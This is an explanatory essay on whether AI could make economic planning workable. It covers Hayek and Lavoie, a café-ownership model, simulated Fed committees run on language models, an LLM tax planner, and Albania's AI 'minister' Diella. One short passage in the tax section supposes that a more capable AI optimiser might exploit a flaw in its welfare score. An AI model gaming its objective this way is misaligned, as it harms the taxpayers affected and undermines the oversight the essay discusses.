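Later members of the Austrian school of economics, to which Mises and Hayek belonged, took the argument further. Don Lavoie's book *Rivalry and Central Planning* (1985) argued that competition itself creates the knowledge. The Daily Economy's *The Knowledge Socialists (Still) Can't Calculate* quotes his definition of rivalry, "the clash of human purposes", and argues that bargaining between people who want different things creates knowledge that could not otherwise exist.

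Suppose a baker suspects that commuters would pay for warm rye rolls at six in the morning. No data set contains the answer, and the commuters don't know either. She outbids a hairdresser for the lease of a shop, hires a night baker and opens. If she makes a profit, others copy her. If she keeps losing money, she closes and the hairdresser gets the shop. Either way, the town learns whether the rolls sell at a profit, which nobody could have found out beforehand by collecting data. To explain why this matters, Conversable Economist's *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible* (2023) quotes Boettke and Candela's point that anyone who assumes away change also assumes away economic growth.

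The baker's suspicion is an example of tacit knowledge, which people use but have not put, or cannot put, into words or data. The philosopher Michael Polanyi developed the idea by asking how scientists recognise a promising problem before they have solved it. He thought this was a skill, like cycling, that no manual can fully convey. Boettke and colleagues argue that spotting a business opportunity is the same sort of skill, which people acquire by working in a particular place, and that central planning wastes it by letting fewer people act on what they notice. They add that AI would not solve the planner's problem, because firms can use AI too, and all the producers together will always use more knowledge than one planner.

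That last step is mistaken because one owner can have many observers. A planner could put a copy of an AI in every bakery and let each copy experiment. It would be harder to reproduce the disagreement among independent owners. A thousand of them will include a few who back ideas that almost everyone else considers foolish, while a thousand copies of one model would tend to reject the same ideas.

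Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, argues that no AI could replace the initiative of entrepreneurs. He sorts agents by what they can do. A speed camera is active, since it responds to a passing car in a fixed way. A chess program is reactive, because it finds its own route to a goal set by someone else. People are proactive, because they can adopt new goals, such as leaving the office for a walk by the lake. Martinelli thinks that an economy needs proactive entrepreneurs, that central planning removes them, and that AI systems can be at most reactive. He concludes that central planning is impossible in principle.

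His argument depends mostly on his claim about AI, which he supports in a footnote by assuming that artificial general intelligence is impossible. Even if he is right about that, the line between adopting a goal and finding a way to reach one is blurred in business. An AI told to make money still has to choose whether to sell rye rolls or umbrellas. If it chooses rolls, the commuters can buy them whether that choice counts as a new goal or as a step towards the old one.

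Megger reaches a similar conclusion through logic. He cites Gödel's proof that formal systems rich enough for arithmetic leave some truths unprovable, and the physicist Roger Penrose's inference that human judgement is therefore not algorithmic. Megger argues that if economies depend on such judgements, no algorithm can replace a market. Penrose's inference is controversial. Even if it is correct, a planner wouldn't have to predict every human judgement to do about as well as markets, which also get a great deal wrong.

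*The Algorithmic Calculation Problem* (2026), a preprint, offers a version of the objection that doesn't depend on what minds are. Foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind today's chatbots, learn from records of economies in which people were already bidding against one another. According to the preprint, these records lack opportunity costs, the value of the best alternative use of a resource. If the baker wins the lease at $3,000 a month, the records show her rent but not the $2,900 the hairdresser would have paid, which measures what the town gives up by letting the baker have the shop. The preprint also uses data on 127 AI companies to study which survive, but evidence about companies in a market cannot show whether a planner could do without a market.

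The records would also become outdated. In a passage that Econlib reproduces, Mises accepted that a new socialist state could rely for a while on the experience of capitalism, but asked what use the prices of 1900 would be to a director in 1949. An AI that learned from market data and then replaced the market would have the same problem.

### Facts that are out of reach, misreported or not yet there

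The objection often called "the knowledge problem" combines at least three separate claims: nobody can gather the data, people have no reason to report them truthfully, and some of the data don't exist until markets produce them. Better AI would weaken some of these claims much more than others.

AI most weakens the claim that local knowledge cannot be gathered. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, list several ways AI turns local knowledge into something people can store and copy. Software reads paper archives, finds patterns that no human had noticed, as in fraud detection, and picks up the habits of skilled workers from transcripts of their conversations or recordings of their eye movements. This matters for Polanyi's argument because knowledge that cannot be written down may still be copied, for example by filming a cyclist who cannot explain how she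 balances.

Some of the knowledge a planner needs will stay out of reach. Martinelli imagines a woman called Sarah who needs a car and whose uncle, the local mechanic, would give her a discount because she is the one asking. A planner could easily store that fact, but nobody has a reason to record it before Sarah goes looking for a car.

Honesty is a separate problem, because people who know the facts may gain by lying about them. Defenders of planning recognise this. P2P Foundation's *Problem with Technosocialism* quotes Cockshott and Cottrell's view that planning needs "the right measures and incentives" as well as the right hardware and software. AI helps where a machine can check what people report. For example, a meter can check the manager's claim about how much gas the oven burns, but no meter can check how much extra pay the night baker says she would need to work on Sundays.

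Auctions provide a partial remedy that doesn't depend on AI. Suppose the highest bidder for the shop wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The baker then does best to bid exactly what the lease is worth to her, because a lower bid could lose her the shop at a price she would have paid, and a higher one could make her overpay. But she bids carefully because the money is hers, whereas a state manager loses little by bidding too much. Megger adds that even a perfect forecast gives nobody a reason to bear the cost of acting on it. Private owners also lie when they profit from it, as plant B's owner did, so they differ from state managers only in degree.

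Collecting data and making predictions help least when the relevant data don't exist yet. No amount of information about white rolls will establish the demand for rye rolls at six in the morning. A planner could produce that knowledge through experiments, such as opening 50 trial bakeries and keeping the five that people liked, and AI could make these experiments cheaper. But a single owner might not pay for enough trials, include enough unusual ones, or close the failures, especially those that somebody important had championed. In a market, landlords and lenders close failing businesses whether or not the owners agree. How well a planner experimented would depend at least as much on the rules it worked under as on the AI's intelligence.

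Acemoglu objects that even if all these difficulties disappeared, better knowledge would make a planner more effective at whatever the planner wants, including harm. When Stalin starved Ukraine in the early 1930s, he had enough information and used it to take as much grain as possible; five million people died. Acemoglu also doubts that today's markets are as decentralised as Hayek's defenders suppose, because the corporations leading the development of AI are themselves centralising information. He favours regulation to keep decisions dispersed. Thinking Machines, an AI company, has used Hayek's argument to criticise its own industry. In a passage that DBx (2026) quotes from the *Wall Street Journal*, it wrote that gathering knowledge "for the use of a centralized intelligence" meets the same obstacle as central planning.

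### The case for planning with AI

Advocates of planning have answers to much of this. In the proposals that Megger surveys, citizens vote on the broad mix of goods to produce, planners continuously update a table of inputs and outputs, and machine learning forecasts demand. Workers earn tokens for the hours they work and spend them on goods. In Cottrell and Cockshott's version, planners compare the price people will pay for a good, measured in hours' worth of tokens, with the hours it takes to make. If a rye roll takes six minutes to make and sells out at a price of nine minutes, the planners order more. Boettke and colleagues object that only a bizarre coincidence would make the two figures equal for every good. But the scheme uses the gap between them to decide what to make more or less of, much as a private baker uses her profit. Planners would make mistakes, but Cottrell and Cockshott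 see no reason to expect worse ones than entrepreneurs make.

This answers part of the objection about missing knowledge, because consumers still reveal what they want. Samothrakis, in a 2021 passage that Boettke and colleagues quote, adds that most people share their top priorities, such as food, shelter, electricity and health. Where consumption changes slowly, ordinary machine learning can forecast it, with help from people's own predictions of what they will need. Boettke and colleagues reply that people who all want shelter still disagree about how much house they would give up for a larger garden. A planner could probably forecast a town's use of electricity or flour quite closely, but would do much worse at forecasting what kinds of houses its residents want.

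A planner that can forecast demand for existing goods must also decide which new goods and methods to try. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020) defends planning in physical quantities and treats the computation as manageable, but it calls the objection that a planner would not know what to compute "still very valid."

Other advocates give up the single centre. Martinelli mentions proposals for decentralised, "democratic" planning but leaves them for another paper, so his claim of impossibility does not cover them. If bakers, millers and neighbourhood councils each drew up their own plans and used software to reconcile them, they would go on deciding the things they know best. They would still need a rule for when a baker and a hairdresser want the same shop. If the shop goes to whoever offers more tokens, the system starts to resemble a market with an unusual form of ownership,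 and if councillors vote on it, they have to judge two businesses that they don't run.

Fernández Salguero (2026) tried to compare the two systems by simulation in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*. Each simulated world has 150 industries and 140 firms. A planner calculates what to produce from imperfect information about demand, while firms in the market version adjust their output as prices change. A score adds up eleven kinds of harm, including unmet demand, inequality and pollution. Over ten worlds, the planner averaged 0.10, the market 0.31, and a market with extra arbitrage and hedging 0.27.

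Fernández Salguero then explains why these results do not show that planning is superior. In a representative world, 41% of the industries had no firms. Only the planner could use the full table of which industries supply which, and the market firms did not have to buy their inputs. The planner's score for violating people's rights was fixed at zero. The simulation includes innovation only as a penalty for missing it, so neither system could discover a new product. The simulation therefore tests how well a planner allocates known goods when it already has most of the data, and leaves out the discovery that Lavoie cared about.

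### Headquarters and two cafés

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig recast the debate as one about firms. They ask who should own an asset when the people who use it know things that headquarters doesn't. Suppose that either a headquarters owns two cafés or each café's manager owns her own. Headquarters and both managers can each make an effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. As in Hart and Moore's yacht example, who owns the cafés affects how much effort each of them makes.

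The model divides the gains by the Shapley value, which gives each of the three parties the average of what its arrival adds, taken over every order in which they could arrive. In half of these orders, a manager arrives before headquarters and has to manage alone, because the model does not let the two managers team up without headquarters. In one sixth, she arrives after headquarters but before the other manager. In the remaining third, she arrives last and completes the group.

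Two numbers then determine how hard she works. The coordination gain, λ, is the factor by which her effort's value rises when headquarters directs both cafés together, so λ = 1.5 means it is worth 50% more. Local autonomy, α, is the share of her effort's value, from zero to one, that she could realise alone with her own café.

Suppose a little extra effort is worth 60 when she works with headquarters and has only her own café to work with.

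- If headquarters owns both cafés, the one-in-six case contributes 60λ/6 = 10λ to her reward. When she is alone she has no café and earns nothing.
- If she owns her café, the one-in-six case contributes 10, because headquarters doesn't control the other café. The cases in which she is alone contribute half of 60α, or 30α.

The cases in which all three are present come out the same under both arrangements. She therefore works harder under central ownership if 10λ is greater than 10 + 30α, or

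λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters has more reason to invest when it owns everything, so central ownership yields the larger total whenever this condition holds. When α = 0.2, the condition requires λ to exceed 1.6.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If λ is 1.5, the manager works harder as an owner because her reward is 16 instead of 15. But headquarters also works harder when it owns the cafés, so central ownership may still be better if headquarters' effort matters enough.

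So far, whoever owned a café could use it. Now suppose that each café is worthless without knowledge that only its manager has and cannot hand over. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call such knowledge inalienable, and a manager who has it is the model's version of Hayek's person on the spot. When headquarters works with one manager, neither can use the other café, so the coordination gain disappears from the one-in-six case. That case now contributes 10 to the manager's reward under either arrangement, while owning the café still adds 30α. Headquarters' incentives no longer depend on who owns what. With α = 0.2, her reward is 16 as an owner and 10 otherwise, and local ownership is better however large λ is.

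If AI can turn the manager's knowledge into something headquarters can hold, the café and the knowledge can change hands together. With nothing else about the cafés changed, the earlier condition applies again, and central ownership is better whenever λ is above 1.6.

### Ten cafés

Headquarters must also be able to use what it receives. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig extend the model to N managers and let headquarters process only K cafés at a time. The coordination gain arises only in those cafés. If the managers are alike, central ownership is better when

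λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With ten cafés and α = 0.2, the second bracket is 1 + 0.2 × 11/9, or about 1.24. If headquarters can process five cafés, the condition requires λ to exceed 2.49, so coordination must make effort about two and a half times as valuable. If AI lets headquarters process all ten, the threshold falls to 1.24. Here too the condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a λ below the threshold leaves the question open.

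Much of that fall comes from the model's harsh assumption that a manager gets nothing from working with headquarters alone if headquarters owns the café but cannot process it. A real headquarters could let the café carry on as before. If the five unprocessed cafés missed out only on the coordination gain, the threshold would be about 1.49 instead of 2.49 by the same arithmetic. More processing capacity would still favour central ownership, but by much less.

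Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite two pieces of early evidence. Chains such as Walmart and Mrs. Fields used computers to move decisions to headquarters, and the four largest firms' share of American retailing rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. That rise fits the model, but most of it came before recent AI, and cheaper transport or mergers could explain some of it. Market share also doesn't measure who makes the decisions inside a firm.

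### Knowledge that moves outward

AI can also move knowledge out of headquarters. In his published reply, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Avi Goldfarb observes that a café chain's headquarters staff know a great deal about marketing and supply chains, while many local decisions already follow a manual. An independent café owner with good AI could forecast demand and manage stock without joining a chain. He cites an experiment in which individuals with AI matched the performance of teams without it on an innovation task. He also expects AI to spread widely, since 40% of American adults under 65 were using generative AI by late 2024, though he says this depends on regulation and on continued competition between models.

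In the model's terms, Goldfarb expects AI to raise α. If headquarters can process all ten cafés but α rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the threshold for λ rises from 1.24 to 1.98. So whether AI favours the centre depends on how much it adds both to headquarters' capacity and to what a manager can do alone. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that headquarters' knowledge may move outward, but still expect centralisation where coordination matters a lot and managers can do little alone.

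Goldfarb's other example is the online platform, which handles payments and logistics while thousands of independent sellers decide what to sell. But a seller who gets nearly all her customers through one platform depends on an owner who can exclude her, so her independence is less secure than one might expect from the number of sellers.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge limits to their argument. People still read faces and handle objects better than machines in some settings, and rare cases provide little data for machines to learn from. Signals take time to travel, so a rover on Mars has to make some decisions itself. Laws may require a human to decide, and people may want a human judge or doctor. Turbulent periods may favour whoever can react on the spot. The two economists expect most of these exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves, but they do not claim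 the change will be quick or steady.

### From a firm to a whole economy

Goldfarb says in a footnote that he has "quibbles" with drawing conclusions about Hayek and command economies from this model, and leaves others to judge that step. The model gives little support for such conclusions because it contains no prices. Hayek argued that people who have never met can coordinate through prices, but in the model no market connects the café managers, and they cannot cooperate without headquarters. The model can help a chain decide whether to buy a café it now franchises, but it cannot show that a planner would do better than a market.

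It also assumes that the value of what the firm produces is known. A real café chain has a fair idea of what its coffee is worth because customers could go elsewhere, and what an oven costs because manufacturers compete to sell it one. Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski overlook this when they argue, in a 2019 article that Econlib quotes, that companies like Walmart have shown that economic planning works. Walmart plans within an economy full of prices it didn't set, and it loses customers to competitors if it plans badly.

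Property and Freedom Society's *Ammous Debunking the AI Can Solve the Socialist Calculation Problem Nonsense* (2026) argues that Amazon can plan for hundreds of millions of people, while a socialist minister in tiny Estonia could not, because Amazon and its partners own property and can calculate. It asserts this without testing it, but it correctly separates Mises's objection from the question of size. As long as outside markets remain, the objection doesn't limit how large a company an AI could run.

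The difficulty would grow as one owner bought out the others. Suppose an AI-run bakery chain bought a flour mill, then a second, and eventually every mill in the country. The coordination gain from each purchase might be well above Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's threshold. But after the last one, the company could no longer compare its mills with an independent one, and it would set the domestic price of flour itself. Imports would still give it a comparison, unless it bought the foreign mills too.

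## Setting interest rates, taxes and market rules

A legislature can change the price of flour without owning a mill. If it taxes milling, millers charge more. One baker then switches to cheaper flour, another raises her prices, and a third drops her plan for a second branch. The legislature has made none of these decisions and may not know the bakers exist. Unlike a manager's instructions, a rule influences people by changing what they find worth doing.

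Rule-setters can therefore manage with much less knowledge than a planner, but they still need to know how people will respond, including those who would rather get around the rules.

### A formula for interest rates

A central bank influences the economy mainly through one short-term interest rate. If a baker owes $200,000 at a variable rate, a rise of one percentage point adds about $2,000 a year to her interest. In the United States, the twelve voting members of the Federal Reserve's Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) set the target for this rate.

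In 1993 the economist John Taylor proposed a formula that roughly described what the Fed had been doing:

rate = 2 + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

All the figures are percentages. The output gap is how far production is above or below the level the economy can sustain. The first 2 is an estimate of the normal interest rate after inflation, and the second is the inflation target. When inflation rises by one percentage point, the interest rate rises by 1.5 points, so borrowing becomes more expensive even after allowing for inflation.

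*FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2026) reports that core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, was about 3.3% in early July 2026. With an output gap of zero, the formula gives an interest rate of 2 + 3.3 + 0.65 = 5.95%. The middle of the Fed's target range was 3.625%, which the formula would give only if production were almost 5% below its sustainable level.

The formula also leaves whoever chooses the inputs a good deal of control over the rate. An oil shock had pushed the broader consumer price index up by about 4.2% over the year, and using that figure gives a rate of 7.3%. If the normal rate after inflation is 1% rather than 2%, both answers fall by one percentage point.

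Economists have long argued over whether central banks should follow a fixed rule. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made the best-known case for rules in 1977. Suppose a central bank promises 2% inflation, and bakers and their staff agree on 2% pay rises. The bank is tempted to cut rates and let prices rise by 4%, because labour becomes cheaper and firms hire more people. Workers learn to expect this and ask for 4%. The country ends up with higher inflation and no extra jobs. It could have avoided the extra inflation if the bank had been unable to break its promise.

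The case for discretion is that no rule anticipates everything. In March 2020, as the pandemic closed businesses, the Fed cut its rate by a percentage point at an emergency meeting. A formula that relied on official output figures would have reacted much later.

An AI could narrow the gap between fixed rules and discretion. It could follow a rule with thousands of conditions, and outsiders could test beforehand how it would respond to a pandemic, for example. But how firmly the rule held would depend on who could retrain the AI, and when. A government that could retrain it before an election would regain the discretion that fixed rules are meant to remove.

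### Twelve simulated central bankers

Kazinnik and Sinclair built a committee of AI agents to study how the FOMC makes decisions. Each agent plays one voting member and runs on GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024. It receives a profile of that member, based on their biography and speeches, and the economic data available at the time, then recommends a rate. The agents then discuss the economy and state their preferred rates. The simulated chair proposes a rate and everyone votes. If a majority dissents, the committee adopts the median of the preferred rates.

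Over 218 meetings between February 2000 and June 2026, the simulation's average error was 8.3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). It came within 25 basis points of the actual rate in 94.5% of meetings. An earlier version came that close in 93% of 215 meetings, with an average error of 9.1 basis points.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because the Fed usually leaves its rate alone. Always predicting "no change" would have come within 25 basis points at 88% of the meetings. The 74 meetings where the Fed changed its rate are a harder test. At those, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, and its average error was 12.8 basis points, compared with 37 for always predicting no change.

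The simulation also started each meeting from the actual interest rate, so its earlier errors did not carry over. Holm-Hadulla (2026), in *Discussion of FOMC in Silico*, notes that the earlier version, which lacked this correction, was much less accurate. He adds that, besides setting the rate, a central bank decides what to tell the public about future rates and whether to buy bonds.

Another worry is that GPT-4o's training data covered most of these meetings. When Kazinnik and Sinclair asked the model directly, it could state the outcome of 97% of them. But the simulation did almost as well on the 22 meetings after the training data ended, and it did badly on some famous ones. For March 2020, it predicted a rate of 0.78%, when the Fed set 0.125%. This suggests that the agents were not simply repeating memorized outcomes, although 22 meetings is a small sample.

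Forecasts recorded before the April and June meetings of 2026 were less encouraging. One pointed to a cut and the other to a rise, but the Fed left rates unchanged both times. Each forecast was off by only 12.5 basis points, so both would count as successes on the 25-point measure. A corrected version got both decisions right, but only after the meetings had taken place.

### Pressure from a president

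Kazinnik and Sinclair also used the simulation to study political pressure. In one experiment, a president wants the July 2026 rate lowered by 100 basis points, to 2.625%. He either influences the chair in private or campaigns in public.

Private influence had almost no effect on the final rate, which was 3.80%, compared with 3.81% without any pressure. Even when the chair proposed exactly what the president wanted, at least ten of the other eleven members voted against it, and the committee fell back on its median. The public campaign lowered the rate by about 10 basis points, although it gave members no new information about the economy. A public demand for an increase of 100 basis points raised the rate by about as much as the campaign had lowered it.

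An earlier draft of *FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2025) simulated a Fed committee with a weakened chair and career incentives for members who might succeed him. One simulated governor dissented in 88% of the runs, but the average rate fell only from 4.42% to 4.38%, within the Fed's existing target range.

Private pressure failed partly because of a rule the researchers wrote, under which a rejected proposal is replaced by the median. The effect of the public campaign is also hard to interpret, because all twelve members run on the same language model, which may drift towards any number in its instructions. Real central bankers might be more stubborn or worry more about their jobs.

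Changing the members had the largest effect. In an imagined slump with high inflation, the researchers replaced four of the twelve with past officials who had favoured either higher or lower rates. The year-end rate differed by 168 basis points between those two groups, while changing the chair moved it by about two. If a country used such a committee to set rates, the people who wrote the twelve portraits might have more influence than the legislators who wrote its mandate.

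### Why prediction is not control

The backtest measures how closely the simulation matches the Fed's decisions, whether or not those decisions were right. In January 2022, when US consumer prices had risen by 7% in a year, the simulated committee wanted to raise the rate to 0.42%. The Fed left it at 0.125%, and this difference counted as one of the simulation's largest errors. Many economists now think the Fed waited too long. To show that an AI makes better decisions than the Fed, researchers would have to estimate what would have happened to jobs and prices if the Fed had followed the AI's advice, which is much harder than comparing two interest rates.

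The Fed's decisions matter because the law lets it set the terms on which banks hold money with it and borrow from it. Predicting those decisions accurately, even with a perfect simulation of the committee, would not give anyone the power to set the rate. The simulation might gain real authority if members started each meeting from the rate it predicted and stopped working out their own.

Central banks use machine learning to forecast and to sort through text, but none has announced that an AI votes on its interest rate. Staff research also gives reasons for caution. One abstract for *Large Language Models in Macroeconomics*, an American Economic Association conference session planned for January 2027, describes a study by researchers at the Federal Reserve Board and two universities. Language models in the study sorted older economic text by topic extremely well but did much worse on truly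 new text. In another study, ChatGPT's real-time forecasts of US inflation were largely inaccurate and out of date, even though it had seemed competitive on past data. Some of this work used models that are now several generations old, and newer ones may do better.

People also still control the objective. Congress requires the Fed to pursue maximum employment and stable prices, and the FOMC defined stable prices as 2% inflation. The president nominates governors but cannot reverse a rate decision. The FOMC can reverse one at its next meeting, usually about six weeks later, and Congress can change the law.

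### A planner that learns taxes

Setting an income tax involves a similar problem of prediction, because people may work less if they keep less of their pay. In 2001 the economist Emmanuel Saez derived a formula for the best marginal rate, which is the share of the next dollar that a person pays in tax. Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, write it as

marginal rate = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e)

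Here e measures how strongly earnings respond when people keep more of what they make. The number a is larger when few people earn much more than the income in question. G is the value society places on an extra dollar for people above that income, compared with a dollar for the average person.

If G is 0.5, a is 2 and e is 0.25, the best rate is 50%. If people respond twice as strongly, so that e is 0.5, it falls to 33%. If e stays at 0.25 but society cares less about high earners, so that G is 0.2, the best rate rises to 62%. Data can help estimate e, but somebody has to choose G.

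The formula treats e as fixed, although people may respond differently once taxes change. In 2020, researchers at Salesforce, a software company, tried to avoid this problem with a system called the AI Economist. Simulated workers gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses, while an AI planner set their taxes. The workers and the planner both learned by trial and error. In the simulation, the planner's taxes achieved a 16% better combination of equality and productivity than Saez's formula, even though some workers learned to shift income between periods to pay less tax.

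The *LLM Economist* uses the same two levels but replaces the game with jobs and the learning algorithms with a language model. Its 100 workers have earning abilities that match US census data. Each has a short biography, such as a 32-year-old entrepreneur who resents high taxes, and chooses only how many hours to work. The planner sets tax rates, observes how hours and welfare change, and then sets new rates. The system divides the revenue equally among the workers. The underlying model, Llama 3.1 8B, is not retrained. The workers and planner improve because the system adds the results of earlier attempts to their instructions.

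A two-person example shows why the planner has to wait for workers to respond. Suppose one person earns $20 an hour and the other $60, and both work 40 hours a week. A 25% tax raises $800, which gives each of them $400 back and leaves the lower earner with $1,000. But if the higher earner cuts back to 30 hours, the tax raises $650 and the lower earner ends up with $925. A planner that adjusted the tax again before the hours changed would be judging the 25% rate by the $1,000 result instead of the $925 one.

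Karten and colleagues saw this in their tests. When the planner could change taxes every 8 steps, it reached 62% of the best welfare score they had found. With 128 steps between changes, it reached 90%, and longer intervals did not help. An AI could rewrite a tax code every day, but doing so might make the code worse.

### Simulated workers and real taxpayers

With the seven US federal tax brackets, the planner's schedule raised the welfare score by 93% compared with actual US rates. A version of Saez's conventional approach that searched for improvements near the planner's schedule raised it by 114%, so the planner had already found most of the gain. Saez's formula also did better than the planner in a simpler test with three brackets and purely rational workers.

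In the seven-bracket test, a worker's score depends partly on whether the language model judges that she would be satisfied with her taxes, so a 93% higher score does not mean that people would be 93% better off. The researchers set the penalty for dissatisfaction so that being out of line by one bracket halves her score, and in one example the planner removed almost all of the penalty. Some of the improvement may therefore come from matching taxes to the opinions in the workers' biographies. A government could get the same improvement by persuading people to like the taxes they already pay.

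The workers also have far fewer choices than real taxpayers, who can hire accountants, take their pay through a company, retire early or move abroad. Karten and colleagues acknowledge that their workers' skills never change and that hours adjust within each tax year. A worker therefore cannot respond to a tax cut by learning a better-paid trade.

The Lucas critique, made by the economist Robert Lucas in 1976, is that past behaviour is a poor guide to the effect of a new policy when people change their behaviour because of it. Suppose a government sees that people earning $100,000 rarely form companies, and doubles their income tax, assuming they still won't. Many then form companies to avoid the higher tax, which they had less reason to do at the old rate.

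Letting simulated workers respond to each new tax deals with part of this problem. Karten and colleagues suggest that elections also help by letting the rules change with the economy. But a language model's predictions of how an entrepreneur would behave come from text that people wrote under existing tax systems. These predictions may be better than assuming a fixed value of e, but only evidence from real taxpayers can show whether they are right.

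A measure that works well as a description tends to stop working once a rule-setter, or anyone else, uses it as a target. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. The welfare score in the *LLM Economist* is a possible example. It divides each worker's utility, or well-being, by her pre-tax income so that poorer workers count for more. A worker with a utility of 100 and an income of 50 contributes 2 to the score. If a badly designed tax makes her work less, her utility might fall to 90 and her income to 40. She is worse off, but her contribution rises to 2.25.

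The planner does not seem to have exploited this, since the distribution of income before tax stayed stable, but a more capable optimiser might. Any government that let an AI set tax rates would need to check the formula for such gaps, and keep checking as the AI improved.

The researchers chose both the score and the brackets. In a country that used such a system, the legislature would presumably choose them, and could reject any tax schedule. The same would be true of a planner that taxed each sale separately, such as Parson's Max. Some versions of the simulation let the workers themselves vote the planner out. With three workers, two repeatedly elected each other and left the third about 25% worse off. With a hundred, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare sometimes jumped and sometimes drifted down.

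### Albania's AI minister

Albania appears to have gone further than any other country in giving an AI a public role in the rules of a market. Its government launched an assistant called Diella on a public services website in January 2025. The state's information technology agency built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026). That September the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella as the minister who would make government purchasing incorruptible.

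Procurement rules shape a market by determining which firms can sell to its largest customer. But Diella never received a minister's powers. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that the decree appointing the cabinet did not list it as a member, and that a separate provision made Rama responsible for setting up and running a "virtual minister". An information technology specialist told DW that Diella was still just a chatbot.

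Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the provisions, but the court refused on 8 October 2026. In its statement, the court held that using AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers (Epoka e Re, *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella*, 2026). It also found that the provisions affected only the prime minister and did not create a new office. The decrees therefore stay in force (Albanian Daily News, *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment*, 2026).

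The court published its full reasoning a month later. According to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), it described Diella as a tool for processing procurement data, with no legal capacity or rights of its own. Because Diella was not a minister, the constitutional tests for ministers did not apply. Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down. The government won the case, but the court's reasoning left Diella with no formal authority.

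Diella has little real authority yet. In a speech published in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama says the state is only now ready to start building the new procurement system. Diella would collect information about each business from more than 40 public registers, so firms would no longer have to gather documents themselves. It would also oversee how officials write technical specifications, set maximum budgets and evaluate bids. The government says people will keep making the decisions. In the agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, the economy minister sets a target of autumn the following year for bringing AI into procurement.

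If the plan goes ahead, those tasks could matter more than the ministerial title. Suppose the specification for a town's school bread contract requires an oven that can bake 2,000 loaves an hour. If only one bakery owns such an oven, the winner is settled before any official compares the bids. An AI that drafted specifications could gain a lot of real authority even if officials signed every contract.

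Goodhart's law would apply here too. Rama points out that only 23% of Albanian contracts attracted a single bid, compared with 32.3% in the European Union in 2025. A low share can be a sign of healthy competition, but if Diella flagged tenders with only one bidder, a dishonest bakery could ask a friend to submit a second bid that was sure to lose.

For now, the prime minister answers for Diella, and the agency that built it can change how it works. Prosecutors accuse the agency's director and deputy director of rigging tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). The investigation was continuing in August 2026, nobody had been indicted, and Diella's development was not among the tenders in question. The case still shows why software alone cannot make procurement honest, because anyone who can alter the program may be able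 to alter the result. A hidden change to the code could also be harder to notice than an official who favours a friend.

Governments have also begun to use AI on the text of laws. *AI in public Procurement* (Brojka, 2026) describes how Albania uses it to translate its legislation and bring it into line with EU law, a task in which the EU has already settled much of the policy. The United Arab Emirates announced a more ambitious plan in April 2025, to set up an office that would use AI to help write and revise laws. A definition or exemption that nobody reads closely can decide who pays a tax, but a draft has no force until someone with the power to pass it does.

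### Platforms as rule-makers

Private companies also make market rules. A company that runs an online marketplace, as Amazon does, decides who may sell there, what share of each sale it keeps and which products shoppers see first, even when it owns none of the goods.

Suppose a woman sells 1,000 bread tins a month on a marketplace for $20 each and pays a fee of 15%. If the fee rises to 20%, she loses $1,000 a month unless she raises her price or leaves. She would at least know about the fee increase in advance. If her tins drop from the first page of search results to the third, she could lose much more and never find out why.

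Large platforms use machine learning for much of their product ranking. Managers choose a goal, such as expected sales per search, and the system learns from millions of past searches how much weight to give price, reviews and delivery speed. If it gives more weight to fast delivery, sellers may pay to keep their stock in the platform's warehouses, although no manager told them to. The ranking acts as a rule, and a machine has worked out most of its content. AI therefore already has more real authority over this kind of rule than over interest rates or taxes, even without counting the algorithms sellers use to set their own prices.

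Sellers change their behavior in response to the ranking, as taxpayers do in response to a tax. When good reviews raise a product's ranking, some sellers buy fake ones, and reviews become a less reliable measure of quality. The platform then adjusts how it ranks products, and sellers adapt again.

The platform's managers can change the AI's goal or restore an earlier version of the ranking, often within hours, and they keep the proceeds. They therefore control the market through the AI, as long as they understand what it is doing well enough to intervene. A seller can complain or sell her tins elsewhere.

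Governments can override a platform, but slowly. The European Commission began investigating Google in 2010 over whether its search engine favoured its own shopping service. It fined the company €2.42 billion in 2017, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024, by which time Google had changed its search system thousands of times. Since that year, EU law has also barred the largest platforms from ranking their own products more favourably than competitors'.

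## Owning and directing a company: what the law allows

A platform's managers can restore an old version of its ranking because their company owns the software and has authorised them to run it. The company can own software because it is a legal person. If a baker incorporates her bakery, the company becomes the owner of the ovens, and she owns shares in the company instead.

### Shareholders, directors and executives

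Shareholders elect the directors, vote on a few major matters such as mergers, and can usually remove directors they dislike. In Delaware, the board, not the shareholders, runs the business. More than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies have their legal home there, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026). Directors owe the company fiduciary duties of loyalty (putting its interests ahead of their own) and care (informing themselves properly before they decide). In a large company, the board delegates most decisions to executives but can take back that authority.

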